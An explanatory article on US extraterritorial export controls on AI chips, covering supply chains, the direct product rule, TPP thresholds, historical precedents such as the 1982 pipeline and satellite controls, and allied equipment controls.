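# Extraterritorial export controls on AI chips and the division of AI hardware supply chains

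## How AI chips are made and how US export law follows them abroad

Extraterritorial export controls on AI chips are a state's rules on the sale, movement and use of advanced processors outside its territory. The United States has by far the most extensive set. An AI chip is a processor whose capacity to train or run large AI models is high enough to bring it under those rules. The graphics processors made by the American company Nvidia are the best known. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the general US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

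China has been the main target of the controls since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said they were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. But the controls also bind companies elsewhere, such as Taiwanese factories, Dutch toolmakers and Malaysian data centers, and their governments have had to decide whether to help, object or write rules of their own. China has responded with its own export controls and with heavy spending on a domestic chip industry. Two long-run questions are whether other states will copy the US practice of demanding reports from foreign companies, and how far AI hardware production is splitting into separate supply chains for different groups of countries. The answers depend a good deal on who makes each part of the hardware.

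### From design file to data center

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that became a common measure of AI computing power, passes through at least four countries before use. Nvidia designs it in California but owns no factory that could make it. AMD also designs competing processors in the United States, as does Google with Broadcom. In China, Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon and Cambricon design AI processors. Design skill is now too widespread for any one government to cut other countries off from it.

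Design software is easier to cut off. Nobody can lay out the H100's 80 billion transistors by hand, and three companies supply most of the programs that do it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German parent but grew out of an American firm. In May 2025 the US government told all three to stop supplying China without a license. It withdrew the order in early July as part of a trade truce. The stoppage lasted about six weeks, which was too short to show how well Chinese designers could manage with domestic programs.

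The finished design goes as a file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips. It does most of its advanced work in Taiwan and has recently opened a plant in Arizona. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the nearest alternatives. China's largest foundry, SMIC, also makes AI chips, but on older equipment and with more waste. TSMC depends on other companies' machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan, supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers. Taiwan could therefore halt most of the world's supply of new AI chips, and the Netherlands, the United States or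 Japan could each prevent a newcomer from building a plant to replace that supply.

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so its makers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data much faster than ordinary memory does. A small group of South Korean companies makes most HBM, according to a Mondaq analysis of the US memory controls of December 2024. The main two are SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron is third. South Korea's position in HBM is close to Taiwan's in fabrication, because a country with chip designers and a foundry still can't make a competitive AI chip without this memory.

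Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a single base so that they work as one part. TSMC does most of this for Nvidia. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms, such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, do the rest. Packaging capacity has at times limited the supply of AI chips more than fabrication has, although a rival can add packaging lines sooner than it can build a leading-edge foundry.

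Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the chips in servers, in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere, and the American firms Dell and Supermicro sell many of the finished machines. No state has much control over assembly, because an assembler can move to another country in months. The servers then go to data centers. The largest buyers are American cloud companies, but Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Host countries control land, power and permits but cannot make the chips, so they are in a weak position if a supplier's government objects to a customer.

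The United States influences this supply chain more through the software and machines used at nearly every stage than through any single stage. Its export law likewise reaches abroad through the use of that software and those machines.

### When a foreign shipment becomes an American matter

An H100 can go from a Taiwanese foundry to a Mexican assembly plant and on to Malaysia without touching US soil. How US export law applies to it depends on two questions. The first is whether the chip is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), meaning within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the second is whether the particular shipment needs a license. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the regulations that settles the first question, warns readers not to confuse the two. Many goods are subject to the EAR but can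 be shipped almost anywhere without a license.

US export jurisdiction covers everything inside the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or were made with specified American technology, software or equipment. Items remain covered as they move. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. Goods that only pass through a country on the way count as going to their final destination. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If a data center company in Johor sells its controlled servers to a company across the street, that sale is an in-country transfer and may need a US license.

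Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is free of US control if controlled US content makes up 25 percent or less of its value, or 10 percent or less if it is bound for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. "Controlled" content means parts that would need a license if sent to that destination on their own. Suppose a German company builds an industrial machine worth $200,000, including $40,000 of US parts that would need a license for either China or Iran. The controlled share is 20 percent, so the company can ship the machine to China without regard to the EAR, but the EAR applies if it ships the machine to Iran.

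BIS has set the de minimis level at zero for certain powerful computers that contain controlled American chips and for certain chipmaking tools. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers have also had no de minimis allowance since 19 November 2026 under the new control on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

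In this industry, though, the value of a product's American parts is a poor measure of how much it depends on American technology. A processor may contain no American parts even though TSMC etched it in Taiwan with machines from California. The direct product rule exists to cover such processors.

Some license requirements depend on the item and its destination, while others depend on the end user or the end use, such as work on a supercomputer in China. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties to whom suppliers may not send specified items without a license. End-use and end-user controls generally apply when the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use or user. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the controls by choosing not to ask.

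Companies can also use subsidiaries to avoid the restrictions. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS (2025) suspended the new rule in November for one year. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency prolonged it.

### The direct product rule and Huawei

Under the direct product rule, the United States can control items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The principle is decades old, but the United States began using it against a single company in 2020.

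In May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip-design company, on the Entity List. American firms then needed licenses to supply Huawei, but TSMC could still sell it most products without one. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon would send TSMC a design from Shenzhen, such as a Kirin phone processor or an Ascend AI processor, and TSMC would make the chip in Taiwan and deliver it to a Chinese customer. The chip was not of US origin, never entered the United States, and contained less American content than the de minimis level. In May 2020, BIS wrote a special direct product rule for chips that Huawei had designed. On 17 August 2020, according to its guidance, BIS widened the rule to chips designed by anyone, so that Huawei could not buy equivalent chips from another supplier.

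Applied to an Ascend processor, the August version works as follows.

1. *How was the chip made?* One of two tests is enough. The chip may itself be the direct product of listed US technology or software. Or it may come from a plant where a "major component" is a direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts. TSMC's production lines contained American machines at many steps, so the second test alone caught the chip.
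2. *Who is involved?* The supplier must know either that a party with a "footnote 1" mark on the Entity List is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, or that the chip will go into something that such a party makes, buys or orders. Huawei and its affiliates carried the mark.
3. *What follows?* The chip is now subject to the EAR, and a separate provision on the Entity List requires a license for it.

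Under US export law, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, needed US permission to supply the Chinese company Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed itself. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020. Huawei eventually moved its designs to SMIC, an early and fairly clear case of an export control pushing a customer toward a separate supplier.

TSMC had strong reasons to comply. BIS can order foreign persons not to take part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR, and a foundry that lost access to American machines, spare parts and service could not keep its plants running for long. Under the regulations, complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse a breach of the other, so a company facing conflicting laws must resolve the conflict at its own risk.

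BIS has reused the design many times. In February 2022 it gathered the scattered versions into one section of the regulations (Federal Register, 2022). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the design to foreign chipmaking machines. By April 2026 the section held separate direct product rules for, among others, supercomputers, Russia, Iran and several groups on the Entity List.

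The advanced computing rule is the version that matters most for AI chips, and it applies whether or not the customer is listed. It uses the same two production tests, adds a list of chips and computers, and has applied to destinations worldwide since January 2025. In November 2026, BIS rescinded most of the regulation that had introduced this worldwide scope but kept the scope itself. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to a carmaker in Germany is therefore subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no license. It would need one if the supplier knew it was going to a data center, in any country, that rented more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

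### Measuring a chip: TPP and performance density

The list of controlled chips turns on numbers. Entry 3A090.a of the US control list covers the most powerful ones, and its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. Mondaq (2025) reproduces the official definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps a second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each such step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually just the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Nvidia publishes a speed of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, and the calculation is short:

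1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Using 16-bit numbers gives the same product, because the chip handles about half as many of them each second. The formula includes bit length for this reason. Nvidia's data sheet also lists a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS does not count that speedup.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), where those use modern, non-planar transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has

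- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. The second threshold is meant to stop sellers from evading the first by selling several smaller chips for the customer to wire together. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 escapes the second threshold only if its designer spreads the circuitry over more than 270 square millimeters. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 810 square millimeters, close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A designer can still stay below the second threshold, but the chip will be large and inefficient.

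These thresholds date from the second of two rules. On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips, computers containing them, supercomputers in China and chipmaking equipment. That rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips with slower links. On 17 October 2023 BIS released a revision, in force from 17 November, that dropped the link speed criterion and added one for performance density. It also extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries, and to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

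One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the first rule would lead firms without specialist lawyers to "over-comply" and refuse lawful trade. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American suppliers. The Bureau rejected the claim that only specialists could follow the rule, but said it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American firms at a disadvantage. It defended acting without notice by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

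Applying a numerical threshold also requires knowing the chip's performance, but a foundry sees a customer's layout and may have only the customer's word for what the finished product does. In 2024 analysts found silicon from TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently obtained through another Chinese design company. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), when a foundry or packaging firm ships an advanced logic chip, the agency presumes that it falls under 3A090.a unless the designer has a recognized status or the firm can show otherwise. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that this presumption covers chips with quite different functions, made with the 16- and 14-nanometer processes of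 the 2010s or later ones, if the exporter cannot get reliable statements about their performance. The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Israel, for example, can no longer qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### A ban, a license and a report

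Very little of what news reports tend to call a chip ban is a ban in the strict sense, which would leave no permission to apply for. The nearest thing in the EAR is a denial order, by which BIS bars a named person from trade in items subject to the regulations.

A license requirement makes a shipment unlawful unless the agency approves it, so its effect depends on how the agency reviews applications. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS reviewed applications for China and other arms-embargoed destinations with a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban, and most others with a presumption of approval. BIS can change this review policy without changing the license requirement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes how BIS moved some applications for China to case-by-case review from 15 January 2026, on conditions that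 include independent testing in the United States and checks on customers. The eligible chips include Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP. Exporters still need a license to ship the H200 to China, but applications that meet the conditions no longer face a presumption of denial.

A reporting duty legally requires a company to give the government information, but not to get its approval. Exemptions often depend on reporting. The official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if certain reports are submitted. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the reports as monthly,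 and its message to data centers in allied countries is that the rule "does not ban US chips".

Reporting by foreign companies predates the controls on AI chips. The de minimis rule has long required a foreign company that has mixed controlled American technology into its own to file a one-time report with BIS before relying on the 25 percent threshold to stay outside US jurisdiction. The report must describe the technology, including the company's own, and explain how the company calculated the percentage.

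## Earlier US controls on pipeline equipment, supercomputers and satellites

The ideas behind the AI chip controls appeared in earlier US controls on other technologies. In 1982 the United States tried to control foreign companies through their American parents and their licenses for American technology. In 1998 it began to require notice and inspection of powerful computers sold to certain countries. In 1999 it moved commercial satellites to its weapons list, so one American part could bring a whole foreign satellite under US law. The United States later withdrew or relaxed all three, which makes their results easier to judge than those of rules still in force.

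### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In 1981 Western European companies were preparing to build much of a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to their countries. The American lawyer Andreas Lowenfeld describes the dispute that followed in the Institute of International Law's *Yearbook, Vol. 65, Part I* (1993). European lenders were to provide $10 billion to $15 billion in credit, which the Soviet Union would repay from gas sales. France and West Germany wanted to rely less on the Middle East for energy, and European steelmakers needed the orders. The Carter and Reagan administrations both disliked the project because they thought the credit was too cheap and feared Soviet power over Western energy supplies, but neither stopped American companies from taking part.

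Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981, and President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible. From 30 December he banned American sales to the Soviet Union of equipment and technical data for refining and transporting oil and gas. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors that European firms were to supply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). European governments did not impose a similar ban, but they did not call the American one unlawful.

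On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to equipment that had never been in the United States. It now covered goods made abroad by

- companies that Americans owned or controlled,
- companies that used American technology under license, even if the license was older than the crisis, and
- companies whose license agreements contained a promise to follow US export rules.

Washington had required such promises in technology licenses since the early 1950s, according to another Congressional Research Service report. It relied on them against General Electric's partners AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy. The control on goods made with American technical data worked much like today's direct product rule. A company that disobeyed could lose its "export privileges", meaning the right to take part in any export from the United States.

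European governments said that the United States was breaking international law. The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, argued in August that a state may regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals, and that the new rules had neither basis. It said that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not on who owns its shares. It also said that the United States could not control technology abroad on the grounds that it came from the United States, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The Community denied that the rules were justified by the protective principle, under which a state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, partly because the United States had issued them under the foreign policy section of its export law and not the national security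 section. That argument would be harder to make against the AI chip controls, which the United States defends on national security grounds.

Britain went further and used a blocking law, which forbids or penalizes compliance with another state's extraterritorial rules. The trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, invoked the Protection of Trading Interests Act on 30 June and told the House of Lords in August that the embargo was "repugnant in international law" (Hansard 1982). He then prohibited named companies from complying with it. France ordered Dresser France, a wholly owned subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries, to finish and deliver its compressors or face criminal penalties. West Germany and Italy backed their companies, apparently without giving them orders.

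In the Netherlands, a customer brought the challenge. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American corporation, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, ground sensors used in seismic surveys. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*, the delivery terms named the Soviet Union, and Sensor later refused to deliver because of the embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), decided on 17 September, the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to perform the contract. The court found that the United States did not have jurisdiction based on nationality, because Sensor was organized under Dutch law and did business in the Netherlands, or based on effects, because exporting geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would not have direct or unlawful consequences in the United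 States. After the judgment, a European company could not count on an American order to excuse a breach of contract, but Sensor was still exposed to American penalties.

The Commerce Department denied export privileges to Dresser France, John Brown, AEG-Kanis and several other companies. Dresser asked an American court to suspend the order against it. The judge refused on 4 November, despite some doubt that the order was lawful. Nine days later Reagan lifted the sanctions, and the department revoked all the denial orders.

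Washington gave way mainly because the dispute was doing it more harm than the embargo was worth. Allied governments raised the sanctions first whenever the secretary of state spoke to them, and the quarrel among democracies had drawn attention away from Poland. American companies strongly opposed the sanctions, and there were resolutions in both houses of Congress calling for repeal. The United States was also still selling large amounts of grain to the Soviet Union. A British minister told the House of Commons (Hansard) that he had raised this anomaly in Washington. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) adds that Washington had not made its aims clear, agreed on them internally, shown that it would bear the costs, or planned for resistance.

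The European companies were better able to follow their governments' orders to deliver because they already had American designs, and Alsthom-Atlantique of France could make the General Electric rotors under license. Even a complete stop to new compressors would not have prevented the first gas deliveries, since the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* forecast that existing lines could carry them in late 1984.

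Timing also helped Reagan withdraw the controls, which he could do as part of an allied agreement on trade with the Soviet Union after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died that November and Poland released the opposition leader Lech Walesa. Lowenfeld says it is unclear how the conflict would have gone otherwise. Nobody found out how long Dresser France or John Brown could have managed without American trade.

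He also writes that there would have been no such conflict if the United States had only imposed a tax or a reporting requirement on Dresser France, because a report need not force a company to act against the policy of the country where it is established. This argument is plausible and bears on today's reporting duties, but it is hypothetical and concerns a subsidiary with an American parent. It is less useful for a company that has no American owner, or one whose own government forbids the disclosure.

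### Notice and inspection of supercomputers

The computer controls of 1998 caused much less trouble with allies. They are a useful test of whether the American government could find out where a powerful computer was and how its owner was using it after export.

From 1996, American companies could sell fairly powerful computers without a license to civilian buyers in China, Russia and other countries that the regulations placed in "tier 3". The sellers had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. After reports that American machines had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress tightened the rules in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to a tier 3 country, and needed a license if a reviewing agency objected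 within ten days. The department also had to inspect every such machine exported since 18 November 1997 after it was delivered (a "post-shipment verification"), even if the sale had not required a license.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the regime several times. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that companies had exported 390 of these computers in fiscal year 1998 and that the department had completed inspections of 104 of them, or 27 percent. The department called all 104 results favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer on site and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of export. Those results did not include an inspection, still open, that had turned up the possible diversion of two computers to a military user. Congress had set no deadline for the inspections, and GAO reported that nearly two-thirds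 of the 286 uninspected computers had gone to China.

American law could require an inspection of every computer, but Beijing decided which ones the inspectors saw. China had not accepted a general right of American officials to visit computers on its territory. The two governments reached an arrangement on end-use visits in June 1998, and the Commerce Department did not inspect machines shipped before then. Johnson (2000), a GAO official, told senators that the department believed asking to do so would be futile.

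The disagreement over access continued in 2008, when GAO found that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on site visits under a newer program that let approved Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licenses. The department replied that it could use a classified agreement from 2004, according to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*. In June 2026 the department's inspector general was still examining whether inspections in China and Hong Kong took place on time (*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, 2026). BIS specialists now study shipping records, licenses and intelligence to decide which shipments of machines and other goods its officers should check, based on risk, according to the inspector general's office.

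Even a successful visit could confirm that a computer was in the right building but reveal little about its use, because the same computer can model both weather and warheads. GAO made this point in its 1998 review, which also found that the information reported to the government about computer exports was incomplete. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) said that inspections of goods with both civilian and military uses provided "limited assurance" of proper use.

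The threshold rose from 2,000 MTOPS to 6,500 in early 2000 and to 190,000 in 2002, a 95-fold increase in about four years. Foreign supercomputers were not the main reason. GAO's 1998 review found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market overseas and had to follow US controls. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar rules, and two of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide said they had made no sales to tier 3 countries.

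Ordinary American products put greater pressure on the threshold. Each generation of mass-produced processors brought more business machines above it, and each of those machines then needed a notice and an inspection. Inspectors had reached about a quarter of 390 computers and could not have kept up with thousands. Raising the threshold kept the workload manageable, but it also exempted machines that Congress had considered dangerous only a few years before. A fixed TPP threshold for AI chips has the same weakness if the chips in common business use come to exceed it.

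Congress had tried to restrain these increases by requiring the president to justify each one in a report on whether buyers could get comparable computers elsewhere, what military uses the newly released machines might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The executive branch could more easily show that a threshold had become impractical than that a higher one was safe. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the July 1999 report covered the first two subjects but not the effect on national security. Johnson said in 2000 that the case for further relaxation relied on forecasts about the next mass-produced processors, not on actual sales. In June 2006 GAO again concluded that the president's justification did not fully meet the law's requirements.

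### Satellites without American parts

The State Department controlled commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) until the 1990s, and in 1996 the government transferred them to the Commerce Department's more flexible system. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate this failure and an earlier one without US officials present, and members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice had aided China's missile program. Congress ordered satellites back to the State Department's munitions list. The transfer took effect on 15 March 1999, according to the *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) of the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS).

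The change mattered to foreign makers because the ITAR has no equivalent of the 25 percent de minimis rule. Milbank's *ITAR Reform* explains that any foreign product containing an ITAR-controlled part becomes subject to the ITAR. A French satellite with one such part could not be sent to China for launch without American permission. Alcatel Space, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) describes a later one, Palapa-D, which Thales was building for an Indonesian operator so that a Chinese Long March rocket could launch it. The Canadian component maker Com Dev said it had bought a lot of American material before the transfer but had since reduced its dependence because of licensing delays.

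American manufacturers lost a large part of the market in these years. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) collects the figures reform advocates used and adds a later figure they usually left out.

| Years | US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue | US rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | 63% | Mostly Commerce Department rules, though State Department rules had applied when customers ordered many of these satellites |
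| 2002–2005 | 41% | State Department rules (ITAR) |
| 2013 | 69% | State Department rules (ITAR) |

The American share recovered by 2013, while the ITAR still applied, and this is the strongest evidence against blaming the rule for the whole fall. But the share might have been higher without the rule. These statistics also count revenue in the year of launch, usually three years or more after the order, so a few expensive launches can move a single year's figure. Via Satellite (2000) reported that world manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and argued that stricter controls had hurt American firms. But a rule from March 1999 can have had little effect on revenue from satellites launched that year. The delay explains less of the figure for 2002–2005, since customers must have ordered many of those satellites after the transfer.

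Much of the rest came from a boom and bust in American telecommunications. The operator Iridium launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, which raised demand in the period that advocates of reform used as their baseline. Iridium and Globalstar then went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. European and Chinese companies were also becoming more capable, with support from governments that wanted their own space industries regardless of US policy.

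Rough estimates suggest that the rule did real damage but that other causes account for more than half of the decline. A fall of 22 percentage points in a world market of around $10 billion a year is worth about $2.2 billion a year. In a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, American companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR licensing problems. That is about $0.6 billion a year, or a little over a quarter of the fall. Ryan Zelnio, in an essay in The Space Review, puts the losses of American satellite makers at $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999. Spread over about six years, that is between a fifth and just under half of the fall. Neither estimate is solid. The survey covered all kinds of space products and relied on companies that wanted looser rules, but it probably also missed customers who never approached an American supplier.

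The "ITAR-free" satellite explains less of Alcatel's growth than its fame suggests. Zelnio notes that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, but its first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005. The satellite may have won Alcatel some orders before then, but it had brought in no launch-year revenue. Hoffner adds that Thales had dropped the line by 2013, and that its most profitable model had never really been free of controlled parts. American suppliers such as Aeroflex had sold components for it without the necessary licenses, and the US government later fined them. Avoiding American parts was harder than the advertising implied, even for an experienced manufacturer with a strong reason to try.

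The change in buying habits probably extended beyond the sales of such satellites. In a BIS survey published in 2014, 257 companies, or 22.5 percent of respondents, said US rules had encouraged foreign firms to design out American space products or avoid buying them. Only 23 said they had moved production or research abroad because of the rules. A separate supply of components was therefore growing on a limited scale, but it did not develop into a complete rival supply chain.

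Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012) reported that the Defense and State Departments had concluded in April 2012 that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list. Congress repealed the 1999 legislation in a defense act that President Obama signed in January 2013, and satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. Defense spending on space was falling and commercial revenue was at a record, which gave the government a reason to help the industry. But Congress kept the embargo on China and allowed no American content in satellites for China. Buyers who had wanted an "ITAR-free" satellite to use a Chinese rocket still faced the same obstacle.

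Opponents of AI chip controls still cite this history. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former congressman who voted for the satellite rule, says it backfired and warns against repeating the mistake with chips. CEPA's *H200*, a commentary from a Washington policy institute, also cites "ITAR-free" products as proof that controls create competitors. The satellite record supports a weaker version of the argument. American suppliers lost sales in friendly countries, where a looser rule would have done little harm to security. There is much less evidence that foreign competitors permanently replaced them.

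### Why the controls held or failed

An ally can defy an American control if its companies can keep working without American supplies. The European compressor makers could do that in 1982, at least for the contracts they already had, but TSMC could not in 2020 because it relied on American machines. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly concludes from the satellite case that controls work better when production is concentrated in a few places than when many countries have interchangeable suppliers. Controls also tend to delay a determined rival rather than stop it, and they become less effective as an advanced technology becomes common.

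Agreement among allies can lengthen the delay. Japan, Germany and Britain also controlled computer exports, so American sellers lost few customers to them, whereas European satellite makers could use the American rule to win customers. But such agreement is hard to maintain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and finds that controls tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. CoCom's members had such disputes even though they shared a more obvious enemy than the United States and its partners do now, and the Soviet Union still obtained important technologies.

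Information was easier to get from exporters than from foreign sites. Exporters gave notice of 938 proposed computer sales under the 1998 law, because an American company that shipped without giving notice risked punishment at home. But American officials needed the Chinese government's consent to see a computer in China. A duty to report from a foreign data center falls between these cases, because Washington can punish a false report by cutting off the supply of chips but may need the host government's help to detect one.

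## Chipmaking equipment and the responses of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

A country that can make its own AI chips does not need to import them, so the United States controls chipmaking machines as well as chips. It has much less power to restrict the machines on its own than the chips, because Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American toolmakers and no American firm makes lithography machines. If only American firms stop selling to a Chinese plant, the plant can buy many of its machines elsewhere and the American firms lose the orders.

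The dispute is mostly about older machines. ASML does not ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer. ASML and Nikon of Japan supply them. A plant can expose the same layer several times to print finer patterns than one exposure allows, but each extra exposure takes time and spoils some chips. SMIC uses this type of machine on its 7-nanometer lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, and China has no domestic equivalent for volume manufacturing.

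The machines also need constant upkeep. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips a Chinese plant produces would fall within 12 to 18 months. By restricting maintenance, the Dutch government can affect machines that have been in China for years, and so can the United States if it can make ASML follow American rules.

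### Dutch and Japanese controls, 2022 to 2024

The US rule of October 2022 required licenses for specified American equipment and restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced chip plants in China. Its new direct product rules covered AI chips and supercomputers but not chipmaking machines, so ASML could still ship a Dutch-built machine with little American content without a US license. At first, the equipment controls mostly affected American toolmakers, and US officials spent the following months trying to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own toolmakers too.

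Japan and the Netherlands both tightened export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list from 23 July. The rule did not name China, but it required individual licenses for exports to most destinations outside a group of friendly countries. The Netherlands had already stopped exports of extreme ultraviolet machines to China in practice. From September, it also required licenses to export ASML's NXT:2000 series and more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal based on Reuters reporting.

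The following month the United States began to restrict two older ASML models, the 1970i and the 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. It removed the de minimis allowance for such machines when they were bound for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country had the machine on its own control list, which the Netherlands did not at that time. Dutch members of parliament asked what the step meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to obtain licenses from two governments.

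In September 2024 the Netherlands put both models under its own licensing, using the American wording for the relevant lithography equipment. ASML then needed export permission from the Dutch government instead of the American one. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for security reasons. That week ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese companies could use DUV machines to make 7-, 5- and perhaps even 3-nanometer chips, but with worsening results and at a cost that made no commercial sense.

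### The American rule of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology or on chips made with it. In December 2024, BIS issued two direct product rules for such machines.

| | Rule based on destination | Rule based on customer |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The supplier knows that the machine is going to China or another arms-embargoed destination | The supplier knows that a company with a "footnote 5" mark on the Entity List is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders |
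| Machines covered | The most advanced types | A wider range, including types that also make ordinary chips |

BIS added 140 parties to the Entity List on the same day. The law firm Covington counts 16 with a footnote 5 designation, including several affiliates of SMIC and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua.

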